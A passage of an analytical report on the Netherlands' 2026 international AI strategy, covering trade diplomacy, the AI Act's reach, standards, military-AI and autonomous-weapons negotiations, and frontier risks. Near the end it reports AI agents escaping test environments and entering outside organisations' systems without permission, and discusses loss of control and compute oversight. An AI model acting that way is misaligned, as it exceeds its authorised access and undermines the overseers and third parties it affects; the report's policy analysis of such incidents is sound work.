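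### Embassies, trade missions and partnerships

For action line 1.2, the government will use its embassies, trade missions and existing schemes for trade and innovation. On a mission, officials take companies and researchers abroad to meet possible customers and partners. The "Future of Compute" mission of November 2025, for instance, went to the United Kingdom to explore AI and new kinds of chips. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency already runs multi-year programmes for groups of companies entering a foreign market. The strategy adds a focus on AI suppliers, and diplomats are meant to find them investors as well as customers.

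This could work well for the tomato company. Dutch greenhouse farming has a good reputation abroad, and an agricultural attaché in Madrid can probably get a meeting with a growers' cooperative sooner than the founders could. An embassy can do much less for a company that has customers but cannot raise €20 million.

Action line 1.3 is about longer cooperation with selected countries inside and outside Europe, including access to each other's test sites. Foreign test sites matter because a model trained on images from Dutch greenhouses may make mistakes in Spanish sunlight. The Netherlands already had innovation pacts with Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The ministers add no partner country, programme or budget, which makes this the vaguest of the four action lines.

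### A reputation for energy-efficient AI

Action line 1.4 builds on the Action Programme for Sustainable Digitalisation, which already promotes energy-efficient AI and green data centres. The Netherlands also belongs to the international Sustainable AI Coalition. It now wants to become known abroad as a leader in sustainable AI, though the ministers do not explain how they would measure that.

The most promising part of the strategy is hardware. Dutch companies and universities have expertise in photonic and neuromorphic chips. Photonic chips use light to carry data, which can take less energy than sending electric signals through wires. Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells and calculate mainly when their input changes, so a camera using one to watch a motionless plant needs very little power. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate considers such technologies suitable for robots,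 medical devices and precision farming, where a machine may have to react at once without waiting for a distant data centre.

Green data centres are a less convincing speciality for a country with an overloaded grid. Efficient chips would let each centre do more computing with the same power connection, but cheaper computing tends to increase demand, so total electricity use could still rise.

### Is it wise to specialise?

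In 2025, the state-owned investment company Invest-NL made the case for specialising, in a study by the AI expert Stefan Leijnen. According to *Netherlands should bet on next-gen and energy-efficient AI*, a summary by NOM, the development agency for the northern Netherlands, Leijnen argues that the country cannot compete with the United States and China in building ever larger language models, and does not need to. He expects the next generation of AI to learn through sensors, robots and contact with the physical world. Dutch companies have an advantage there because they own specialised data and machines that a competitor cannot easily copy.

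Leijnen still supports some investment in models. He calls for investments of €20–30 million in growing AI companies, and of more than €100 million in makers of hardware and foundation models, the general models on which others build applications. One investment of the larger size would use up most of the €120 million. Invest-NL makes such investments, so it has an interest in this advice, but the ministers also see the lack of venture capital as a problem.

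It is less clear which sectors the Netherlands has chosen. The table compares the list in action line 1.2 with the five sectors in the November AI vision, the sectors Leijnen favours, and the five Monterie calls the most promising for industrial AI in the EU.

| Sector | July strategy | November AI vision | Invest-NL study | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High-tech manufacturing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
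| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logistics or transport | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defence or security | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Water | Yes | No | No | No |

All five EU sectors are also on the July list, so the choice of sectors distinguishes the Netherlands from countries trying to build the largest models, but hardly from Germany or France. Logistics was dropped and energy added between July and November, but companies and universities need a specialisation to last for years if they are to plan around it.

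The case for specialising is strongest in chip-making, where Dutch companies have measurements from their own machines that nobody else can collect. It is also good in greenhouse farming, where they can sell the software together with seeds, sensors and climate systems. Health is more difficult because privacy rules and incompatible records make hospitals' valuable data hard to combine, and a company that succeeds in Dutch hospitals must start almost from scratch in the German health system. The ministry hopes the Groningen factory will help hospitals predict which treatment suits which patient. In logistics, the port of Rotterdam provides plenty of data, but much of it belongs to international shipping companies that can take it to a developer anywhere.

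The main objection to specialising is that many applications still depend on models made elsewhere, because Europe has no advanced models of its own. The Dutch government acknowledged this lack to MPs in August. When Fable 5 was suspended in June, a Dutch company that had built its product on it would have had to switch models or stop serving its customers. A supplier can also raise its prices or launch a competing product. General models keep improving too, so they may eventually do a specialised task well enough that customers no longer need the specialist.

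Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, took the opposite view in a speech in September. She argued that the EU does not have to develop groundbreaking technology itself to get the most value from it, because the value lies in using AI in factories, operating theatres and farms. Earlier technologies partly support this, since many companies have grown rich using computers and software they did not make. But those companies could usually keep using what they had bought, whereas a company that rents a model over the internet can lose access to it overnight.

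How much this matters depends on the product. Recognising a diseased tomato leaf takes a fairly small model, which the Wageningen company could train in Groningen and run on its own cameras. The company could use an American model for the chat window where growers ask for advice, and replace it with a European or open one if necessary. A company that sells only the chat window has much less protection, which an export mission would not change.

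## Which rules for civilian and military AI does it want others to adopt?

Under action line 3.1, the Netherlands promotes three texts abroad as reference points: the AI Act, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The ministers mainly want international rules to protect human rights, the rule of law and stability, but they also expect some commercial benefit from their third goal. For example, a Utrecht company that sells software for ranking job applicants will find it easier to expand to Seoul if the law there resembles the law at home.

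### Three texts for civilian AI

Only the AI Act sets fines, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for banned practices and 3% for most other violations. It applies to anyone who sells or uses AI in the EU, including foreign companies and public bodies. Since February 2025 it has banned a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and using AI to read employees' emotions. Since August 2025 it has also required the makers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data.

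Most of the act concerns high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, credit and border control. The Utrecht company will have to look for risks throughout its product's life, check the training data for bias, keep logs and write technical documentation. It must also design the software so that a recruiter can understand a ranking and overrule it.

These high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The ministers are therefore asking other countries to follow rules whose central part does not yet bind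 European companies. The negotiators also agreed to ban systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

In its December 2025 reply to the AIV, the Dutch government (2025) called the framework convention the first legally binding international agreement on protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the risks of AI. Each state that joins must assess those risks, make sure people can find out when AI has seriously affected their rights, and give them a way to complain. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the same duties or choose different measures, which leaves a large gap because private companies build most AI. The convention has no court, and the member states check on each other through reports and meetings.

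The Council of Europe opened the convention for signature in September 2024. Signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. But the convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and it applies only to those that ratify. The United States signed under Joe Biden, and his successor is unlikely to ratify. The Netherlands is one of the first countries to try out HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system affects rights. Officials use it to work out where a system could do harm, consult the people affected, judge how serious the harm would be and plan how to reduce it.

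UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its recommendation in 2021. It is not binding, but it covers more countries and more subjects, from education to the environment, than the other two texts. Governments agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not hand decisions about life and death to machines. China agreed too, which shows how little a country risks by doing so. The recommendation is useful mainly for its questionnaire, which helps a government find gaps in its laws and skills. The Netherlands was the first European country to complete it. The United States had left UNESCO before 2021, returned in 2023 and will leave again at the end of December 2026.

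### Can European rules become the world standard?

The ministers write that European regulation could become the global standard because the EU market is large and Europe moved first. Anu Bradford, whom the AIV cited on European innovation, named this the Brussels effect. A foreign company does not want to lose so many fairly wealthy consumers, so it adapts its product to European law. If making a separate version for everyone else costs more than it saves, the company sells the European version everywhere. It then has a reason to ask its own government for similar rules, so that domestic competitors face the same costs.

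AI fits this mechanism only partly. A recruitment company that removes bias from its model for European customers will probably give the better model to everyone, because training two would be wasteful. But the company can easily limit other measures to Europe, such as registering the system with the authorities or telling applicants that software ranked them. A company can also release a product later in Europe, or not at all. In 2024 Meta decided not to release a new model in the EU that could handle images, citing unpredictable regulation.

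The cabinet saw an early sign of the Brussels effect when OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. This is weak evidence, because the code helps companies comply with a law that already applies to them in Europe. Mistral is also European, and Meta refused to sign. The evidence would be stronger if companies took the same precautions for customers in countries that do not require them.

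Other governments may also copy the law itself. In a footnote to the strategy, the Dutch government cites South Korea's AI Basic Act and Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 as examples.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banned practices | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extra duties for very powerful models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
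| Payment to creators whose work trains AI | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of world turnover | 30 million won (under €20,000) | 50 million reais (about €8 million) or 2% of turnover in Brazil |
| Stage reached | Partly in effect | In effect since January 2026 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024 |

South Korea borrowed the idea of separating sensitive uses, which it calls "high-impact" instead of "high-risk", from ordinary ones. It left out the bans and set fines too low to matter much to a large company. The government also promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. Much of the law promotes the industry, for instance by supporting data centres. Even so, it took effect almost two years before the EU's postponed duties for recruitment software will, so in practice Europe will not be the first mover there.

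Brazil's bill is much closer to the European model, and senators went further than the EU in some places, notably on payment for authors and musicians. But the ministers still cited it as a bill in July 2026, more than a year and a half after the Senate passed it to the Chamber of Deputies, and it is poor evidence of global influence until it becomes law.

The four middle powers that the cabinet named in November are a fairer test, because the ministers did not pick them to illustrate this argument. Of the four, only South Korea has a comparable law. Canada's bill, which also had a category for high-impact systems, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that has no fines and relies mostly on companies to cooperate. Singapore prefers voluntary guidelines. In the United States, Colorado passed a law in 2024 that resembled the European rules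 on high-risk systems but then postponed it, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI at all.

Legislators in many countries now follow the EU in sorting AI by risk, but they decide for themselves what a high rating requires. The ministers are right that other countries already use the act as a "reference". It is not yet a "global standard", and the ministers say that becoming one depends on effective enforcement and on Europe's ability to develop technology itself. The postponement weakens enforcement, and Europe has few advanced models of its own.

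### Who decides what the law means in practice?

The AI Act requires the Utrecht company's training data to be "sufficiently representative", but it does not specify how many older applicants the data must include or which statistical test the company should use. Technical standards, the subject of action line 3.2, are supposed to answer such questions, and they may affect the company more than anything diplomats say about the act.

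In 2023 the Commission asked two private European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the high-risk duties. Their members are the national standards bodies, such as NEN in the Netherlands. Each national body gathers experts from companies, universities, public authorities and interest groups, and sends some of them to a European committee, where they draft a text and try to agree on it. The national bodies then collect public comments and vote, with more votes for larger countries. If the Commission approves the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Companies may prove compliance another way, but few small ones will want to pay for the legal advice this requires.

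Standards for the rest of the world come largely from ISO and IEC, which have a joint committee on AI. The Europeans adopt some of these standards unchanged and write their own where the AI Act demands more. Each country has one vote in ISO, but taking part requires years of meetings. Employers usually pay for their experts' time, so large companies are better represented than small ones or human rights groups. The ministers worry that China is pushing hard to shape international standards to fit its own interests and state-centred view. For example, Chinese companies have proposed facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many poorer countries adopt.

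The Netherlands wants standards that explicitly take account of human rights and effects on society. Such standards are hard to write because they raise political and legal questions as well as technical ones. Engineers can agree on how to measure a recruitment tool's error rate, but not settle on technical grounds whether a higher rate for women is acceptable. A standards committee that decides this is in effect making law, though nobody elected its members. If it leaves the question open, a company can have its tool certified and still not know whether a court will find discrimination.

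The ministers mention two Dutch initiatives. The Capacity Building Journey trains people in AI standards. The AI Standards & Policy Network, whose members the ministers do not name, is meant to bring countries, standards organisations and policymakers together regularly to make standards work across borders. A Kenyan official who learned how to comment on a draft standard could help Kenya use its ISO vote, which counts as much as Germany's. The network could therefore bring the Netherlands considerable influence for little money, provided that the Dutch also help countries like Kenya pursue their own interests.

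### Algorithms in public view

The human rights part of action line 3.3 consists mostly of persuasion. The Netherlands will use the EU, NATO, the UN, the Council of Europe and talks with individual countries to raise the issues of discrimination, disinformation and excessive reliance on AI. It will also support civil society organisations and share what it has learned at home. The ministers also intend to look at how AI combines with quantum technology and biotechnology.

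The strategy's main example of Dutch practice is the algorithm register, a public website where government bodies have described their algorithms since December 2022. A citizen can look up what a system is for, what data it uses and what part an official plays in the decision. The country learned the value of this openness from a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and used nationality in a system that selected applications for checking. The scandal brought down the cabinet in January 2021.

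The register is a good model to promote abroad because other governments can copy it cheaply. But no law obliges Dutch public bodies to register every algorithm, so when a system is missing, citizens cannot tell whether it doesn't exist or was never entered. An entry gives journalists, researchers and regulators a place to start investigating an algorithm, but it does not make the algorithm fair. The data protection authority has criticised the foreign ministry's visa algorithms, and the ministry could make a more convincing case abroad by explaining what it changed afterwards.

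The Netherlands will be better placed to do this in 2027, when it chairs the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, in the usual rotation from May to November. Dutch ministers want to use the post to bring more countries into the approach based on the three texts. A chair can put the framework convention on the agenda, host a conference and press individual governments to ratify. Because the term is only six months and ratification usually needs a vote in a national parliament, the Dutch would have to start lobbying well before May.

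### Too many forums

The ministers complain that the number of international forums on responsible AI has grown sharply in recent years, while efforts remain fragmented and the main players disagree. As a result, they write, international agreements have too little effect. They promise to concentrate on a few coalitions and processes most likely to spread European norms, judge each initiative on what it adds, and work with EU partners to simplify the system and remove duplication.

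The complaint is fair, because a small foreign ministry can easily spend its time preparing statements for meetings that mostly repeat one another. In 2024, UN members decided to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The OECD has its own AI principles and has absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, with 44 countries. A separate series of summits has moved from Bletchley Park to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

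But the ministers name no forum that the Netherlands will leave. They list the Council of Europe, the UN, the OECD, the Global Partnership and the Freedom Online Coalition as places to gain support for their approach, and add the new standards network. They also plan to join the international network that tests advanced AI. The Freedom Online Coalition shows why a regular review would be useful. The Netherlands founded it with the United States in The Hague in 2011 to protect human rights online, and it has more than 40 members. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States was leaving. The coalition may still be worth the effort, but it can no longer give its members the influence on Washington that it once did.

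### REAIM, from The Hague to A Coruña

The AI Act and the framework convention both exclude military AI, so the Netherlands has promoted separate norms for it. The House had asked for an international dialogue on the subject, and in February 2023 the government hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague. Diplomats, military officers, companies and academics attended.

| Summit | Final text | Endorsed by |
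|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 countries, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 countries, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 countries present, without the United States or China |

None of the texts is binding. In The Hague, governments mainly agreed that the subject was important and that they should use military AI responsibly. In Seoul, they were more specific about human involvement, data management, reliable systems and explainable results. The third text was meant to turn these ideas into practice, but it was poorly received. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, links this reception to the "America First" policy in Washington. In A Coruña, Ruben Brekelmans,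 then the Dutch defence minister, called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but each fears restricting itself while its adversaries do not.

Judging by the numbers, many countries will sign a general statement, but fewer will sign one that begins to affect what their armed forces do. The loss of the United States also has a political cause, since it endorsed the two earlier texts under another president.

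The Netherlands also set up a Global Commission of independent experts in 2023. Its report, *Responsible by Design*, came out on 23 September 2025, and prime minister Dick Schoof presented it at the UN General Assembly. The report makes recommendations to states, armed forces and the AI industry. Its central idea is that developers should build legal and ethical requirements into a military system from the beginning, because they may be unable to add them later. For example, an instruction manual cannot fix a targeting program that is unable to show an officer why it marked a building. In a letter on military AI of 15 December 2025, the Dutch government (2025) told the House that the defence ministry was examining how to apply the recommendations to its own organisation.

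In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN, introducing the first General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, which a large majority adopted. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI systems from design to disposal, and asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views in a report, which appeared in June 2025. A second resolution in 2025 called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Such resolutions do not bind states, but they involve many countries that no REAIM host could have persuaded to sign a declaration.

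The July strategy adds a plan to work with like-minded countries, defence institutes and companies on research into the conditions for responsible military AI.

### The expert group on autonomous weapons

The best-known part of this diplomacy concerns lethal autonomous weapons. In 2016 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, created a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. The Dutch disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. The group had to formulate elements of an "instrument" without "prejudging its nature", so the elements could end up in a treaty, a political declaration or nothing at all. It had to do this by consensus, which in practice gives every country a veto.

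In den Bosch kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. If an officer sends a drone to search an area for radar installations and destroy any it finds, the drone would qualify, even though the officer chose the type of target.

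Many of the draft's bans repeat existing law, which forbids armies to use weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether or not a computer controls them. The draft's main contribution was its demand for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with measures to make this more concrete. The officer with the drone should limit the area, the duration, the kinds of targets and the number of attacks, and be able to switch it off in time. The drone should not be able to change its mission significantly by learning in flight. A person should assess the legal obligations, taking ethics into account. Before using such a weapon, a state should test it in realistic conditions and train its operators not to trust it too readily.

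The definition excludes much of what AI now does in war. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day of its war with Iran. If people then approved and carried out each strike, the chatbot was not part of an autonomous weapon under this definition, however little time they had to check its work. REAIM and the UN resolutions cover such systems. The Dutch government considers the two discussions separate and complementary, but SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, warned that states may be missing a chance to bring them together. SIPRI has a point, since the same officer may use both kinds of system on the same day, under the same time pressure.

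### The last night in September

Support for a treaty grew during 2026. In March, 41 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By 4 September, the last day of the group's final session, the total had reached 76, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitor with links to the campaign for a treaty. The 76 included 70 of the convention's parties, which is a majority, but the group cannot make decisions by majority. In den Bosch told Al-Monitor (2026) in March that states would realistically miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement.

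The group did reach consensus on a report, after the United States and Russia had weakened it. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), another summary of the *Post* investigation, reports that they forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. InternetUA adds that the two delegations, each with around ten lawyers, proposed changes for about 15 hours in closed meetings, and that other delegates struggled to keep up. The report also lost its reference to ethics and its requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably. The *Post* relied partly on three anonymous sources, but Austria publicly confirmed the general account the following week. Its delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

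The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Berendsen called the result "an important step" and announced that 128 states had reached consensus. That number is less impressive than it sounds, because consensus only means that nobody present objected. By that Friday morning, 53 states had spoken in the formal meetings.

In den Bosch went further when he presented the report to diplomats preparing the convention's review conference, calling the elements "a monumental result", according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He pointed out that the states had agreed on what an autonomous weapon is and that using one requires human judgement and control, which is real progress after ten years of talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations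 Growing* (2026) was more critical of the final text but described it as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. At the same meeting, however, the Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters gave up part after part of it to win over those two countries. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still refused,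 and by 3:30 supporters had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions and restrictions.

Løvold favours a treaty and writes with some anger, but other accounts describe the same outcome. States will spend the next two years drafting an instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), although nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states had left open whether future measures would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

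The Dutch chair can take credit for producing a text that every government could accept, including those at war. Given the veto, a more forceful chair might not have achieved a stronger text.

### A treaty or voluntary norms?

Supporters of a treaty want one rule for everyone. Austria argued in September that without legal clarity, countries will develop many national interpretations that undermine international law. A treaty also lasts longer than a declaration, which a new government can ignore, as the United States showed after Seoul. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to go beyond existing law. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, which may not recognise when a soldier is surrendering, and allow others only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

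The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines suggests that such rules can work without the great powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, yet production and trade fell sharply because so many other countries did. Autonomy is harder to ban because an inspector can recognise a landmine, but a drone that needs permission to fire may differ only in a software setting from one that does not. Several European countries bordering Russia have recently left the mine ban, which shows that countries can abandon legal commitments under threat.

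The argument for voluntary norms is that the law of war already applies to every weapon, so armies mainly need help applying it. Governments can agree on testing and training much faster than on a treaty, and revise the guidance when the technology changes. Allies can also use this guidance in joint exercises and purchasing. The Dutch government thinks it important for states that develop or use autonomous weapons to join any agreement, and a voluntary text should be easier for them to accept.

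REAIM has seriously weakened that last point, because the United States and China rejected its latest text even though its texts are voluntary. Voluntary norms are still useful among countries that intend to follow them, but they have not been proven to restrain the countries whose weapons cause the most concern.

Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* attributes part of the deadlock in Geneva to treating a binding treaty as the only question. The Netherlands could require human review of AI-selected targets in its own forces and propose the same rule to its NATO allies, while supporting a treaty among willing countries. None of this would require Russian consent. The strategy does not settle whether the Netherlands would join such a treaty outside the convention. In July the ministers could still leave that question to the expert group, but the group's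 mandate has now ended.

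## What does it do about the dangers of the most advanced AI?

The ministers list several risks of AI. People can misuse it for cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, and systems can make mistakes or behave unpredictably. Wider effects include the energy that data centres consume and the erosion of human autonomy. The ministers cite the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report divides the risks in much the same way, but it also covers one that the ministers leave out: loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

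| Danger | Where it appears in the strategy | What the ministers propose |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Throughout the analysis, and in action lines 3.3 and 3.4 | Detect and limit them with other countries, building on Dutch experience in cyber diplomacy |
| Disinformation | In three lists of risks | Raise it in international bodies; detect and limit it with other countries |
| Mistakes and unpredictable behaviour | In half a sentence of the analysis | Nothing specific, though technical standards and shared testing would help |
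| Escalation | At the end of action lines 2.4 and 3.4 | Explore compute governance; seek international agreements |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Nowhere | Only a promise to look at how AI combines with biotechnology |
| Loss of human control | Nowhere | Nothing |

The emphasis on cyberattacks is understandable, since they already happen and the Netherlands is good at dealing with them. On 24 September, the intelligence services, the police, the public prosecutors and three other bodies warned in a joint statement, *AI versnelt de dreiging* (AIVD, 2026), that AI is making attacks larger, more complex and more frequent. They called on executives to prioritise cybersecurity.

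The ministers don't explain what they mean by escalation. In security policy it usually means a conflict that gets worse faster than either side's leaders intended, for instance because their automated defences react to each other. That reading fits action line 3.4, which also covers risky military uses of AI.

The omission of loss of control is odd, because the MPs who requested the strategy in 2024 had raised it, and so had Van Weel in 2025. In April 2026, Aerdts told an MP that she shared experts' concerns about increasingly autonomous AI assistants, including about human control (Aerdts, 2026, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*). In June, a parliamentary committee asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop or further regulate development. Aerdts began her answer by describing a gradual process in which AI gets better at more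 and more tasks (Aerdts, 2026, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*). The strategy appeared 17 days later and includes no point at which the government would stop or further regulate development.

### The 2024 threat analysis and Nicolaï's questions

The Dutch general and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the national counterterrorism coordinator had considered the problem earlier, in their analysis of 10 December 2024, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Heightened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"). They concluded that AI which could gain control over people by itself was "for the time being" no threat to national security, and rated the chance that it would affect national security as very small. They expected that deliberate use of AI by malicious people would matter most in the following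 years.

This was a reasonable judgement at the time, when the best AI agents usually failed at software tasks that would take a person more than an hour. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments during internal cybersecurity evaluations and entered the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation the same day. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also disclosed cases of agents entering outside systems without permission.

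Peter Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked five members of the government on 25 September whether the 2024 judgement still held. He also asked whether it was still enough to look mainly for a hostile person, group or state behind an AI threat (Nicolaï, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*). In these incidents, a company gave its agents a legitimate test, and the agents chose harmful methods the company had not intended.

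The incidents show that serious harm can occur without a malicious person, a possibility the services gave little weight in 2024. The incidents do not directly refute the 2024 analysis, because breaking into a server falls far short of gaining control over people. Anthropic found that its own models had pursued their tasks recklessly but had not tried to hide what they were doing. The prediction about malicious people may also still be right, since criminals and foreign states attack Dutch organisations every day. The services had written "for the time being", so they could revise their analysis without contradicting themselves.

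Nicolaï's legal questions are the most useful part of the document. The government is consulting the public on a new law for the intelligence services. Under the draft, the AIVD would investigate people and organisations whose aims or activities raise a serious suspicion that they endanger the state. Nicolaï asked who or what the AIVD would investigate if the danger came from an AI system: the company, its directors, its developers, the software or the computers it runs on. He also asked whether the AIVD could start an urgent investigation if an AI system unexpectedly attacked vital infrastructure.

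For the AIVD, the gap may be smaller than he fears, because the draft covers "aims *or* activities", so a careless company could qualify without meaning any harm. The wording for the MIVD is more of a problem, because it refers to activities with the *purpose* of harming the armed forces' security or readiness, and an agent that gets into a military network during a test may have no such purpose.

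Nicolaï's first question, about which Dutch or European authority could order such a system to stop immediately, is harder to answer. An intelligence service can investigate an American company but can't switch off its computers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model. However, the act does not apply to testing before a model is put on the market, when an escape from a test is likely to happen.

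It is unclear whether the five have replied. Chris Stoffer, a member of parliament who leads the conservative Protestant SGP, shares Nicolaï's worry, although the SGP and the Party for the Animals agree on very little else. On 10 September he submitted questions about press reports that an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Aerdts (2026) replied on 26 October, partly on behalf of the justice minister, in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's*.

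### Agreements for a crisis

Action line 3.4 is only two sentences long. The ministers promise to work with other countries to detect, prevent and limit AI-driven threats. They also promise to seek agreements on the safe development and use of AI, access to it, transparency and crisis response. They do not say which countries or organisations they would approach, or what the agreements should contain.

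Such agreements might be useful if, for example, an agent escaped from a test in California and entered the network of a hospital in Zwolle. The hospital would notice an intruder and have to report a serious incident to the authorities within 24 hours. To the National Cyber Security Centre, it would look like an ordinary criminal attack. The centre wouldn't know that one phone call to the developer could end it, and the developer might not have noticed that anything was wrong.

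An agreement on transparency could oblige the developer to warn affected countries as soon as it discovers an escape. One on crisis response could provide a contact person who is available day and night and can order the agent stopped. One on safe development could require the company to separate its test computers properly from the internet, which would be better than any response afterwards. Rules on access would matter more for misuse, because they determine who can use a model that is good at breaking into networks.

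Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, reports that other governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised in the Paris declaration of 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Joining it would be a concrete step for the Netherlands towards what the ministers promised in 3.4. But a promise to share warnings is weaker than a duty to do so, particularly when a company would have to report its own embarrassing mistake.

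### Why governments might watch the computers

The promise to explore compute governance is a single sentence at the end of action line 2.4. The ministers want to discuss the responsible use and oversight of powerful AI infrastructure with like-minded countries, to limit misuse and escalation. They placed the promise under sovereignty, next to export controls, although compute governance could do as much for safety as for sovereignty.

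Governments can find the computers that train advanced models much more easily than they can monitor software, which anyone can copy in seconds and send anywhere. These computers contain tens of thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few companies, and they need large buildings, cooling equipment and a high-capacity grid connection.

The AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must notify the Commission. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a company with 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Including cooling, the chips would draw about 14 megawatts, roughly the average use of 50,000 Dutch households. That much demand is difficult to hide from a grid operator, and the most advanced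 models need far more.

Governments could build on this in several ways:

- Chipmakers could report who buys large numbers of AI chips, and the buyers could report resales.
- Cloud companies could verify the identity of customers who rent thousands of chips at once, as banks do with people who open an account.
- Developers could announce very large training runs in advance, with a description of their safety measures.
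- Inspectors, or security features built into the chips, could check whether those announcements were true.

The last of these would matter most for an agreement between countries that distrust each other, such as the United States and China. It is also technically the hardest, because an inspector has to learn how a company is using its chips without learning its trade secrets.

Oversight of this kind would miss a lot. Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of performance, so a fixed threshold gradually stops catching dangerous models. They can also make a model much more capable after its main training, or divide the training among several smaller sites. Someone who downloads an open model, or steals a closed one, can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. Counting chips would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because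 OpenAI's computing capacity is already well known and the failure was in the separation between a test and the outside world.

The choice of partners is another weakness. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States and China, so an arrangement among like-minded European countries would cover very little of it. The Dutch have influence over how chips are made through ASML, but its machines can't be used to track where the finished chips go. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, with their large chip industries, would be more useful partners than most EU countries. The Netherlands could also fund research into verification, which would be useful even if the great powers don't start negotiating for years.

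### The international testing network

In action line 3.3, the Netherlands makes a firmer promise: it will seek to join the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its current name in December 2025, after the United Kingdom had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name and the United States had dropped "safety" from the name of its own.

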